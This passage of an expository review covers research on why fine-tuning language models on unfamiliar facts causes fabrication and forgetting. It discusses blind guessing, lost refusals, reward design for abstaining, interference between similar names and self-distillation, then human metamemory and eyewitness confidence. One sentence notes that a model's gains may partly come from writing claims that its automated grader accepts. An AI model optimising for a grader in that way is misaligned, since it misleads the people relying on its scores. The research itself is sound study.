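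Ye and colleagues updated the parameters after every eight examples and Gekhman and colleagues after every 128, so Ye's single pass contained 240 updates, about as many as five of Gekhman's passes. Even so, the damage was much larger than the three-point difference at the early stop in the table above. When Llama 3 8B trained on unknown facts, its accuracy averaged over the five groups of test questions was about nine points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. Ye and colleagues also confirmed the surprising result about training data, since both Llama 3 models did best after training on facts that the base model had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time.

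In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people so that they would not have to guess which facts a model had already learned. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B further pretraining on short biographies of 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it for three passes on questions about the four attributes. When the birth-year questions covered only people missing from the biographies, the model's accuracy on the birth years of people in the biographies fell from 55% to 25%. The other attributes gave similar results, each with a drop of about half or more, and accuracy on real-world questions fell by a smaller amount. Experiments with other models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, supported the same conclusions.

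Accuracy also fell when the training answers included worked reasoning. One task asked for the year of the tenth anniversary of a person's death, and each training answer stated the year of death before adding ten. After the model was trained on people absent from its earlier training data, its accuracy on this task fell from 68% to 9%.

Dang and colleagues also found that the total share of unknown facts poorly predicts the harm. A few unknown facts did little damage if the training set also contained known facts of the same type, but even a small number did severe damage when every fact of that type was unknown. Lack of practice may explain part of this damage, because removing the known facts also removes the examples that would teach the model to answer that type of question correctly. But accuracy on the separate real-world questions fell too, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain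 all of it. Dang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated these tests with four question types from EntityQuestions. A developer's small set of demonstrations about an entirely new subject is therefore riskier than its size suggests.

The damage may also come earlier than Gekhman and colleagues saw. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly reduced its performance on those it had learned about in pretraining, while it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing some of the old facts back into the training data only partly helped. If performance on old facts can drop before the model learns the new ones, early stopping protects less reliably than the PaLM 2-S results suggest.

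### What a model does when it has no answer

Kang and colleagues started from the difficulty of learning unfamiliar facts. A model with no useful association for a group of questions can't easily learn each answer. It can still reduce its loss by giving all of them the same well-chosen distribution of answers, which they call a "blind guess":

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

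Here L is the loss and s is the training signal for each unfamiliar example, which is a target answer in SFT and a reward function in RL. In SFT, the distribution that minimises this sum gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues proposed that a model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and defaults to it when later questions are unfamiliar.

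A blind guess is cruder than the guessing in the birth-year example because it ignores the question. Guesses can't be literally blind on open questions, since a model asked for a birthplace will normally name a place, but blind guessing is a clear prediction for multiple choice.

Kang and colleagues tested how the training answers to unfamiliar questions affect a model's predictions. They used MMLU, a collection of exam questions with options A to D, and the base model Llama 2 7B. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. In one training set, the four letters were equally common among the answers. In the other, they were equally common only for familiar questions, and the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less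 familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards 25% for each option, and the model trained on the second moved towards 50% B and 50% C. The researchers plotted questions with the right answers A, B, C and D separately, so an excess of B and C answers in the test can't explain the shift.

The more important comparison used TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called it unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models on the same questions:

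- The always-answering model trained on the right answer to every question. It got most familiar questions right and gave more and more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar.
- The matched model trained on right answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. It also got most familiar questions right, but abstained more and more as familiarity fell.
- The random model trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, placed on questions at random. How often it abstained did not depend on whether the question was familiar.

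The random model is a real version of the earlier example in which the writers' abstentions were unrelated to what the model knew. "I don't know" answers are useful only if they fall on questions that this particular model can't answer. The always-answering model is closer to what worried Goldberg and Schulman, since its training answers were all correct and it fabricated anyway.

However, the matched model may have learned to abstain on obscure topics in general, rather than on questions whose answers it doesn't know. Testing this would require questions that look equally obscure but differ in whether the model knows the answer. The cut-off also classes a question as unfamiliar even if the base model answers it correctly five times in twelve, so the matched model was trained to decline questions about some facts that Gekhman and colleagues would have put in one of the Known categories.

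In the 2025 version of their paper, Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiments with Mistral 7B and saw the same behaviour. Mistral 7B is still an older, small model, and they note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions better than the many that are partly familiar.

These models started as base models and had no settled habit of abstaining. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested a model that did, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through SFT and RL. It initially declined 3,189 of their 21,036 questions (15%). They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model declined 758 questions after training on one unknown fact, and none after training on one unknown fact and ten that it knew well.

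Adding known facts made the refusals disappear completely, so unknown facts can't be the only cause. Training on any set of examples that always give an answer may be enough to remove the habit of refusing. Pletenev and colleagues used a high learning rate and ten passes over the data, so a lower rate or fewer passes might preserve more refusals. Losing a refusal was sometimes an improvement, because in every setting the researchers analysed, the fine-tuned model correctly answered some questions that the original model had declined.

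### The same fallback with rewards

The blind-guess hypothesis also predicts that a model trained with RL will respond to unfamiliar questions with whatever earns the highest average reward. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and tried rewards of −3 and 0 for abstaining. On MMLU, a random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining when abstaining earns −3. When abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 60%.

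As expected, the models trained with the penalty for abstaining moved towards random guesses as questions became less familiar, while those trained without it moved towards abstaining. The result was the same on TriviaQA. All these models had first gone through SFT on a mixture of right answers and abstentions, with 50% abstentions for MMLU and 40% for TriviaQA. The experiment supports Schulman's proposed division of labour between SFT and RL, but it also shows that RL with the wrong reward produces as much guessing as SFT on unfamiliar answers.

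In these tests, a program could check each answer. For longer texts, developers often rely on scores from a reward model, which also has gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. Half the familiar training examples had right answers and half had wrong ones. When all the unfamiliar examples had right answers, the reward model learned to approve unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones, and when they all had wrong answers, it learned to reject unfamiliar answers. A reward model trained on a better-informed writer's correct statements can therefore learn to approve claims beyond its knowledge, much as a model that imitates those statements learns to make such claims, and can then reward fabrication in the model it is supposed to correct.

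Researchers compared two reward models for training Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and summaries of film and book plots. Both reward models learned from texts that an automated checker, FActScore, had split into separate claims and labelled true or false. One learned from texts written by GPT-3.5, whose knowledge differs from Llama 2 7B's. The other, called conservative, learned from texts written by Llama 2 7B itself. Unfamiliar claims in those texts were mostly false, so the conservative reward model learned to give such claims low scores.

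| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| RL, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Compared with SFT, training with the conservative reward model reduced the number of false claims while the number of true ones stayed the same or rose, so the improvement did not come simply from shorter texts. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. However, FActScore both labelled the reward models' training data and graded the final texts, so part of the improvement may come from writing claims that FActScore accepts.

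## Whether the damage is learned guessing or overwritten memory

The answers that Gekhman's model lost could reflect either a learned habit of guessing or damage to the stored facts. The developer should address a guessing habit by changing the demonstrations, and damaged memory by changing how training updates the parameters.

### Three explanations of the lost answers

The habit explanation is that a model trained to answer without a stored fact learns to guess on other questions too. Answering every question wouldn't by itself cause the damage, because a model that knows Milan is in Italy and always answers will answer "Italy". The habit must be strong enough to make the model guess even when it has the fact stored. If it is, the harm should depend on how many unknown facts the model trains on, regardless of their subject.

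The capacity explanation is that the model runs out of room to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. A full model can learn new facts only by losing old ones. The losses should affect all kinds of facts and grow with the number of new facts learned.

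The interference explanation is that the model has room for new facts but stores facts about similar things in overlapping ways, so learning one town's location disturbs what it has stored about other towns. If so, the losses should be concentrated among facts that resemble the new ones.

### A loss that needs unknown facts

Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions against each other, mainly on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. Their questions asked for the country a place is in, a capital city, or the language or country of origin of a creative work. They sorted the facts much as Gekhman's group had, but kept only those the base model produced under all 20 prompts and those it never produced. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested on held-out known facts.

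During the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers trained on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5-7B lost 11–12 points of held-out accuracy.

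Accuracy fell more on facts that the base model had produced under only some prompts, from about 64% to 43% in the small model. Accuracy on facts it had produced only occasionally, when sampling, fell from around 16% to about 14% after training on the full mixture, but to 4–5% after training on well-known facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising easy recall may suppress more effortful recall, which would fit Gekhman's finding that the best-known facts are not the best training data.

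The experiment shows that unknown facts cause the loss of well-known ones, but all three explanations predict that.

### Bergadena and the random identifiers

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places with two kinds of names. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a real country at random and always asked "Which country is X located in?", so only the names differed. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In every run, the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly.

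With name-like places, the loss on held-out facts grew with the number of new facts and reached 39 points at a million. With random identifiers, it stayed between 0 and 4 points at every size. The losses were similar when the researchers replaced the real countries used as answers with invented ones or random labels, at 38–41 points for a million name-like places and about 4 for a million identifiers.

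This is hard to explain by a general habit of guessing, because both versions contained the same number of unsupported answers. It is also evidence against a simple lack of storage capacity, since both versions required the model to store the same number of facts.

A defender of the habit explanation could reply that random identifiers are easy to recognise, so the model might have learned to guess only when it saw one, whereas training on names like Bergadena taught it to guess about anything that looks like a town. To test intermediate cases, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each town-like name with pieces of random identifiers and trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind. Before training, they had measured how similar the base model's internal representations of these names were to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations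 point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises steadily with similarity, with no sudden jump when a name starts to look like a town's. A guessing habit could also spread gradually, but if it spreads according to how the model represents the names, it is hardly different from interference.

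The experiment doesn't show whether similar meaning or similar spelling matters, since "Bergadena" both looks like a town name and shares pieces with "Bergamo". Dang and colleagues varied meaning and wording separately, but in whole questions rather than names. After they trained a model on unknown facts, its accuracy fell by 17–19 points on tasks worded similarly to the training task, whether or not the meaning was the same. It fell by 6–7 points on tasks with different wording. Shared wording may therefore cause more of the harm than shared meaning, so the common term "semantic" interference could be misleading.

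### How learning about one town changes another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject has a key, the vector that represents it inside the model, and the memory converts that key into a score for every possible answer. The model gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys have length 1, a training step that raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena also changes it for Milan:

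$$\Delta s_{\text{Greece}}(\text{Milan}) = \Delta s_{\text{Greece}}(\text{Bergadena}) \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose that for Milan, Italy scores 5.0 and Greece 4.6, and that the training step adds 1 to Greece's score for Bergadena. If the overlap is 0.5, Greece gains 0.5 for Milan as well and overtakes Italy, so the model now puts Milan in Greece. If the new place is a random identifier with an overlap of 0.05, Greece gains only 0.05 and Italy stays ahead. (The step also changes Italy's score a little, which this example ignores.)

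The new facts push the model towards many different countries, and the pushes partly cancel. They leave a random disturbance whose typical size is proportional to the overlap and to the square root of the number of new facts. This explains why more facts did more harm when the names were similar. It also explains why the model lost more of the facts it had known less securely, since the correct answer's lead was smaller and easier to overturn.

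The theory is worse at predicting how much damage occurs. If we use the similarities in the table as overlaps, a million random identifiers should cause about six times as much disturbance as 10,000 name-like places (0.45 × √1,000,000 = 450, against 0.71 × √10,000 = 71). But the identifiers did less damage, at most 4 points compared with 10.3 for the places. Much of the 0.45 may reflect features that all names share and that do little harm, but nobody has shown this. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative.

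They also found more direct evidence that the stored facts had changed. In the first pass, the internal representations of held-out places shifted by about 5%, whatever the new places were called. The shift then grew to about 11% when the new names looked like real names, but stayed near 5% when they were random identifiers.

### Full, overwritten or only hidden

Capacity does matter when a model has little of it left. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained two very small models on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on more Spanish, with a penalty for drifting from their earlier outputs. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers often train small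 models for a long time, so limited capacity may add to the damage in practice.

Limited capacity can't be the main cause in the place-name experiments. Choosing among 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such facts need less than 8 million bits, plus whatever it takes to tell the names apart. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold 3 billion bits. Even if pretraining had already filled the model, learning the identifiers should have displaced about as many old facts as learning the name-like places did.

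"Overwritten" may still be too strong a word for what happens to the old facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts collapsed before the model had learned more than a few new ones. It then recovered without further training on the old facts when the new facts were random details about invented people, though a slow decline followed. Recall never recovered when the new facts were the makers of real products.

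In both cases, the researchers restored most of the old facts by removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction had no effect. The direction they removed appears to push all the model's representations towards the new answers, which hides the old facts without erasing them. This general pull towards the kind of answer found in the new data looks rather like a habit, which suggests that habit and damaged memory are less distinct than they first appear.

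Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model and chose new answers that didn't overlap with the old ones. In small models they trained from scratch, recall declined slowly and steadily when the new answers came from the same pool as the old. Kaplan's main place-name experiments used real countries for both old and new answers, so lasting erosion is more likely there. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw a similar difference with an artificial grammar and bilingual text. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed a behaviour, while the representations behind it lasted much longer.

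Researchers also disagree about which part of the model causes the damage. A language model has attention layers, which carry information between words, and feed-forward layers, which seem to hold many of the facts. Dang and colleagues found that after training on unknown facts, their model paid less attention to the person's name when it began its answer. Forcing the attention layers to keep their old outputs reduced the damage. But *How do language models learn facts?* found that attention patterns stayed very stable while old facts disappeared, and reproduced the loss in a tiny network with no attention layers. Kaplan found that training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training the whole model, which suggests the damage comes from those layers. The attention effect may be real, but it doesn't seem necessary for the loss.

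### Keeping the old facts

If interference is the cause, a developer should be able to teach new facts without losing old ones. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation, which keeps a model's outputs close to its earlier ones. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, then trained on the full mixture with a penalty for next-token probabilities that differed from the copy's. They also tried updating only the attention layers.

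| Training | Unknown training facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | (none in training) | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the accuracy loss from 15 points to about 2 and still let the model learn almost all the new facts. Methods that limited changes to the parameters did much worse, with held-out accuracy of at most about 83%. In a test with 10,000 name-like places, the self-distillation penalty worked just as well when it covered only the 76 tokens with the highest probability under the copy at each position, but applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The likely tokens include the competing answers, such as Italy and Greece, so holding their probabilities steady prevents one from overtaking another.

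Freezing protects old facts more crudely, by preventing the model from learning new ones. This is useful when a developer wants to teach a format or tone and the facts in the demonstrations are incidental. However, in the 7–8 billion parameter models, updating all the attention weights still did damage, so the researchers had to restrict training to one kind of attention weight.

Both remedies also helped on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Kaplan and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples and tested the model on facts related to those in the data. Ordinary SFT finished 7.4 points below the best score in any run, self-distillation 1.7 and attention-only training 0.9. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's answers to the reference answers 52% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary SFT and 47% for attention-only training. The factual test had just 229 questions,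 so the final gap between ordinary SFT and self-distillation is about 13 questions. Ordinary SFT also ended only 2.6 points below the base model, so the practical problem looks smaller than the 15-point loss suggests.

A simpler remedy, from Dang and colleagues, is to save some known facts for the end of training. When known facts made up 20% of the data and came last, accuracy was close to that of a model trained on known facts alone. Shuffling the same data worked less well. The late facts also helped with types of fact they didn't include, so they probably did more than refresh particular memories.

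None of these results guarantees that the model's other behaviour survives. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) used short answers to teach three instruction-tuned models new facts from technical and biomedical documents. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by an average of 45 points, and the typical IFEval answer shrank from 190 words to 20. Adding a penalty that kept the models close to their earlier outputs on the new-fact answers barely helped, and scores still fell by 43 points. When the penalty was applied instead to the models' own earlier answers to general instructions, scores fell by only about 3 points, and the models learned about as many new facts. Self-distillation therefore protects behaviour mainly in the contexts where the developer applies it.

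### Questions the model could never answer

Shi and colleagues also show that a model can learn a habit and new facts in the same run. Their models learned from the demonstrations to give short answers, and did so even when asked for letters and worked solutions. A habit of answering without knowledge could spread the same way. The interference experiments don't rule this out, because they test something else.

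Like Gekhman's group, Kaplan and colleagues count only lost facts as hallucinations. For those errors, interference explains the data better than a habit of guessing. But the imitation argument is mainly about questions the model could never answer. If a model trained on Bergadena and similar places puts Milan in Greece, it has lost a fact that self-distillation might have preserved. But the same model could also name a country for a village it has never encountered, when it should have answered "I don't know". That error involves no lost fact. Self-distillation may even preserve this behaviour, since the saved copy had just been trained on 8,000 questions that all received answers.

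*How do language models learn facts?* shows more clearly what happens with unfamiliar subjects. It followed a small model as it learned invented biographies from scratch. At first, the model's predictions for every person simply matched how common each birthplace or employer was overall. As soon as it began to learn facts about particular people, it also became overconfident about people it had never seen, giving high probability to wrong details. This happened without fine-tuning or demonstrations of question answering, so at least some fabrication comes from the process of learning facts.

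The model's confident wrong answers about strangers also make new facts harder to add. It must first unlearn them, and its existing knowledge degrades as it does. Further training on people who had appeared only rarely in its earlier training did not cause such rapid damage, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%. Despite these wrong answers, the model was less confident about strangers than about people it had seen, so it had some information to tell them apart.

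SFT can still determine whether a model uses such information. Kang's models defaulted to whatever answers their training had attached to unfamiliar questions, and in Pletenev's experiments a model stopped refusing after training on a handful of examples that all gave answers. The explanation for both results is a habit of answering, not interference between similar names. One training run can therefore damage what the model knew and teach it to answer when it doesn't know. A developer who tests only known facts will miss the second problem.

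## How people monitor their own memory and when their confidence predicts accuracy

People can often tell that they know something even when they can't recall it. Someone who can't name the largest planet in the solar system may still be sure they could pick it out of a list, and they are often right. Psychologists call a person's knowledge of their own memory metamemory. It matters for training language models because people regularly say "I don't know" about gaps in their own knowledge, and a model doesn't learn to do this by imitating people whose gaps differ from its own. Experiments since the 1960s show how people judge their own memory and when those judgments are wrong.

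### Predicting the answers one can't recall

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, on how far people can trust the feeling that they know an answer they can't recall. Participants first tried to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions. For each answer they couldn't recall, they predicted whether they would recognise it, and then they took a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were fairly accurate. Researchers still use Hart's term "feeling of knowing" and the procedure of recall, judgement and recognition.

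Psychologists have since repeated the procedure with children, older adults and geography students, using material from nonsense syllables to the names of entertainers. The feeling usually predicts recognition better than chance but far from perfectly. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) measured this relationship in 32 students, who answered general-knowledge questions until each had missed 21. From sets of three missed questions, the students chose the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise, which produced a ranking from the strongest feeling to the weakest. On a test with four options per question, they recognised 49% of the answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

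The experimenters measured the link between ranking and recognition with gamma, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1 and is based on pairs of questions, one recognised and one not. The average gamma was 0.29, which means that, ignoring ties, the recognised question ranked higher in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because students can pick the right answer without knowing it, either by guessing or by ruling out the other options.

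In another test in the same study, the experimenters showed students only the right answer, flashing it on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, slightly longer each time, until the students could read it. Students tended to need fewer flashes when their feeling of knowing the answer was stronger, but the link was weak (a gamma of −0.16).

These results don't show that people look inward to make the judgement, because a student could do better than chance just by knowing which topics are obscure. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) tested this by comparing each student's feelings with predictions based on other people. The student's own feelings were better than other people's feelings about the same questions at predicting which answers the student would later recognise, so they contained some private information. But the share of other people who could recall the answer was a better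 predictor still.

### Judging and acting on the judgement

A person who senses that they don't know an answer may still give one. Psychologists still use the framework in *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which is based on this distinction between monitoring memory and controlling it. The framework divides the mind into an object level, which learns and retrieves, and a meta level, which holds a simplified model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions back, such as to start, continue or stop a search. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Control needs monitoring to guide it because it doesn't provide any information about the object level.

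People monitor their memory at several stages. They judge how hard something will be to learn, how well they have learned it, whether they would recognise an answer that they can't recall, and how sure they are of an answer they have given. Nelson and Narens report that the first three of these judgements don't correlate strongly, so people probably don't rely on a single measure of memory at every stage.

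Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own memory as readings from an imperfect instrument, and they study how those readings are distorted. Even distorted reports matter, because people act on them. In one of their experiments, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were certain they would recall it. They later recalled only 49% of the items. Since they could have studied longer, they had probably misjudged what they had learned.

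### A direct look at memory, or a guess from clues

Hart's explanation was that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory without retrieving it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the monitor in this direct-access account to a computer's list of file names, which shows whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they had never learned, and it would explain how someone can be sure of knowing a name they can't recall.

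The rival accounts hold that people use clues to infer whether they know something, so their feeling of knowing is wrong whenever the clues are misleading. One clue is familiarity with the question. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) trained people on two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some often enough for them to memorise the answers. For each problem, participants had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. This was meant to be too short for them to retrieve the answer before deciding. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate.

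Their choices were usually good. But some problems kept the familiar numbers and changed the operation, so that people who had practised a multiplication now saw an addition. They had never learned the answers to these problems, yet they chose retrieval as often as they did for the original ones. Across the experiments, the feeling of knowing correlated more strongly with how often people had seen the parts of a problem than with whether they knew the answer.

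Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, designed an experiment to rule out the possibility that people mistook the trick problem for the original and sensed the original answer, as a defender of direct access could argue. A quarter of the trials used special problems, which participants answered on only about two of every seven appearances. On the other appearances, participants chose between retrieving and calculating, and then the screen went blank. The special problems became familiar, but participants had few chances to learn the answers.

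The 20 participants knew the answers to 9.6% of the special problems and 25.9% of the ordinary ones. Yet their preference for retrieval grew with the total time they had spent looking at a problem, and once the researchers controlled for that time, the type of problem made no difference. Participants felt that they knew answers they had barely had a chance to learn. This is strong evidence that familiarity with the question drives the quick judgement, but weaker evidence about slower judgements, where people have time to search their memories.

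### When anything that comes to mind counts

In his accessibility account, Koriat proposed that people judge whether they know an answer by trying to retrieve it and noticing how much comes to mind and how easily. Someone who remembers that a name is foreign, has three syllables and starts with K will feel that they know it. According to Koriat, people can't directly check whether these fragments are right, so wrong fragments should strengthen the feeling too.

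Earlier experiments couldn't test this because they treated wrong answers differently from correct ones. Koriat gives the example of a question asking which tiny principality lies between France and Spain. The experimenter moved on if the participant said "Andorra", the correct answer, but asked for a feeling-of-knowing judgment if the participant said "Liechtenstein". That request could reveal that the answer was wrong. To the participant, the two cases are alike because an answer came to mind in both.

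In his own test, Koriat showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, the students named the colours of words on a screen for about 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing the letters. They then reported as many letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but one wrong letter cancelled all the points for that string, so they had reason to leave out letters they doubted. Even when they had recalled all four letters, Koriat asked them to rate the chance, from 0 to 100, that they would recognise the string among eight options. They then took the recognition test.

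| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

The feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters students reported, and so, with one small exception, did recognition. Koriat also compared strings for which students had reported the same number of right letters but different numbers of wrong ones. More wrong letters went with a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, but with poorer recognition in 15 of 19. Twice, a student recalled the string from the previous trial and so reported four wrong letters, yet confidence in these cases averaged 90%.

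The feeling was still accurate overall, because 88.8% of the letters students reported were right. With so few wrong letters, counting all the letters was nearly as good as counting only the right ones. Koriat therefore attributes the feeling's accuracy to the accuracy of memory. People don't need to inspect what they have stored if what comes to mind is usually true. The scoring rule probably raised accuracy in this experiment by discouraging guesses, but Koriat notes that people also make few false reports when they recall lists freely and may say whatever comes to mind.

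The accuracy of the feeling then depends less on how hard a test is than on how often the answers that come to mind are right. Suppose someone says "I know" whenever any answer occurs to them. On a hard test of 100 questions, they draw a blank on 80 and think of answers to 20, of which 18 are right, so their "I know" is correct 90% of the time. On an easier test, they think of 90 answers and get 60 right. They know far more of the answers, but their "I know" is correct only 67% of the time. Their self-knowledge looks better on the hard test largely because they draw a blank on most questions they can't answer, instead of thinking of a wrong answer.

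### How far each account holds

The familiarity and accessibility accounts can both be true if they apply at different moments. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) varied both clues and found that each strengthened the feeling of knowing, but that accessibility mattered mostly when the question was familiar. This pattern appeared when people judged after a delay, but not immediately. The finding is consistent with people first reacting to the question, then searching their memories only if it seems familiar.

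Wrong fragments may not always strengthen the feeling of knowing as much as right ones do. *The relationship between feelings-of-knowing and partial knowledge for general knowledge questions* reports a test of 26 people, who gave their feeling of knowing before saying what they could remember about the answer. The feeling predicted recognition only when they had some correct partial knowledge, and it was stronger when they had more of it. With general knowledge, people can check fragments against each other. Someone who recalls that a composer was Norwegian and that his name was Verdi can tell that something is wrong. Koriat chose random consonants because they don't allow this check, and he expected this kind of reasoning to matter more for real-world knowledge.

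He also allowed that right information tends to come to mind more easily than wrong information, so ease can help people tell a right answer from a wrong one even though they have no separate access to the truth. This evidence doesn't rule out direct access, but the clues explain most of the results without it. People's mistakes in these experiments follow the clues, and people who could detect the stored answer should not have made them.

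### Questions that reverse the relationship

If people base their confidence on clues that usually go with being right, they should be more confident in their wrong answers on questions where those clues mislead. Koriat showed this in 1976. In an earlier study, he had asked people to match pairs of English opposites with their translations in unrelated languages. They did better than chance and were more confident in their right answers. For the 1976 study, he deliberately included many words for which most people preferred the wrong translation. Confidence still rose with accuracy on words that most people got right, but on words that most people got wrong, those who answered correctly were less confident than those who didn't.

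People's confidence had tracked how strongly an answer attracted them, and in the earlier study the attractive answer was usually correct. Koriat (1995) concluded more generally that people's judgments of what they know are accurate as a by-product of their memory being accurate, and fail when their memory does.

Koriat's later work extended this to confidence in general-knowledge answers. Under what he called the consensuality principle, people are more confident in the answer that most others also give, whether or not it is correct. To explain this, Koriat proposes that each person draws a handful of considerations from a pool that most people share, and is more confident the more consistently those considerations favour one answer. Steyvers and Peters note that language model researchers have independently arrived at much the same idea, sampling a model repeatedly and measuring how often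 its answers agree.

To see how the reversal works, suppose 100 people are asked to name the capital of Australia. Eighty answer "Sydney" with an average confidence of 75%, and 20 answer "Canberra" with an average of 60%, so the people who are wrong are more confident on average. On a question such as the capital of France, the same mechanism makes the people who are right more confident. With the same people using the same clues, higher confidence will therefore go with right answers on a test made up mostly of ordinary questions, and with wrong answers on a test made up mostly of questions like the Australian one. Similarly, William Brewer and Cristina Sampaio found that confidence predicted accuracy in memory for ordinary sentences but not for deceptive ones, where people readily accepted a new sentence that resembled one they had read.

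A single measure of how well someone's confidence predicts their accuracy therefore depends on the questions as much as on the person. Deceptive questions are rare in ordinary life, and experimenters usually have to search for them. But a confidence signal would be most valuable for these questions, and people can't identify them by examining their own confidence more closely, because the wrong answer feels better supported.

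### Eyewitnesses

When a witness picks a suspect from a line-up, police and courts rely on the witness's confidence to judge whether the choice is accurate. Many psychologists once taught that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and court cases seemed to support this view. Brandon Garrett, a legal scholar, studied the trials of people whom DNA evidence later cleared, and found that witnesses had identified many of them in court with complete certainty.

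John Wixted and Gary Wells argued in a 2017 review that this lesson confused a witness's confidence at the first identification with their confidence at trial. They concluded that confidence is highly informative if investigators record it at the first identification and run the test fairly. A fair test has one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the others in the line-up. Investigators tell the witness that the culprit may not be present, and the officer in charge doesn't know who the suspect is. In experiments that met these conditions, high-confidence identifications were very accurate and low-confidence ones were much less so. By the time of a trial, a witness has often seen the suspect again and learned that the police agree with the choice. In more than half of the transcripts Garrett examined, the witness admitted to having been unsure at first, which fits this account.

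In Koriat's terms, the clue a witness uses in a fair first test depends on memory of the crime. In later tests, the suspect's face is familiar because the witness has seen it in the line-up, much as the trick problems were familiar to Reder and Ritter's participants.

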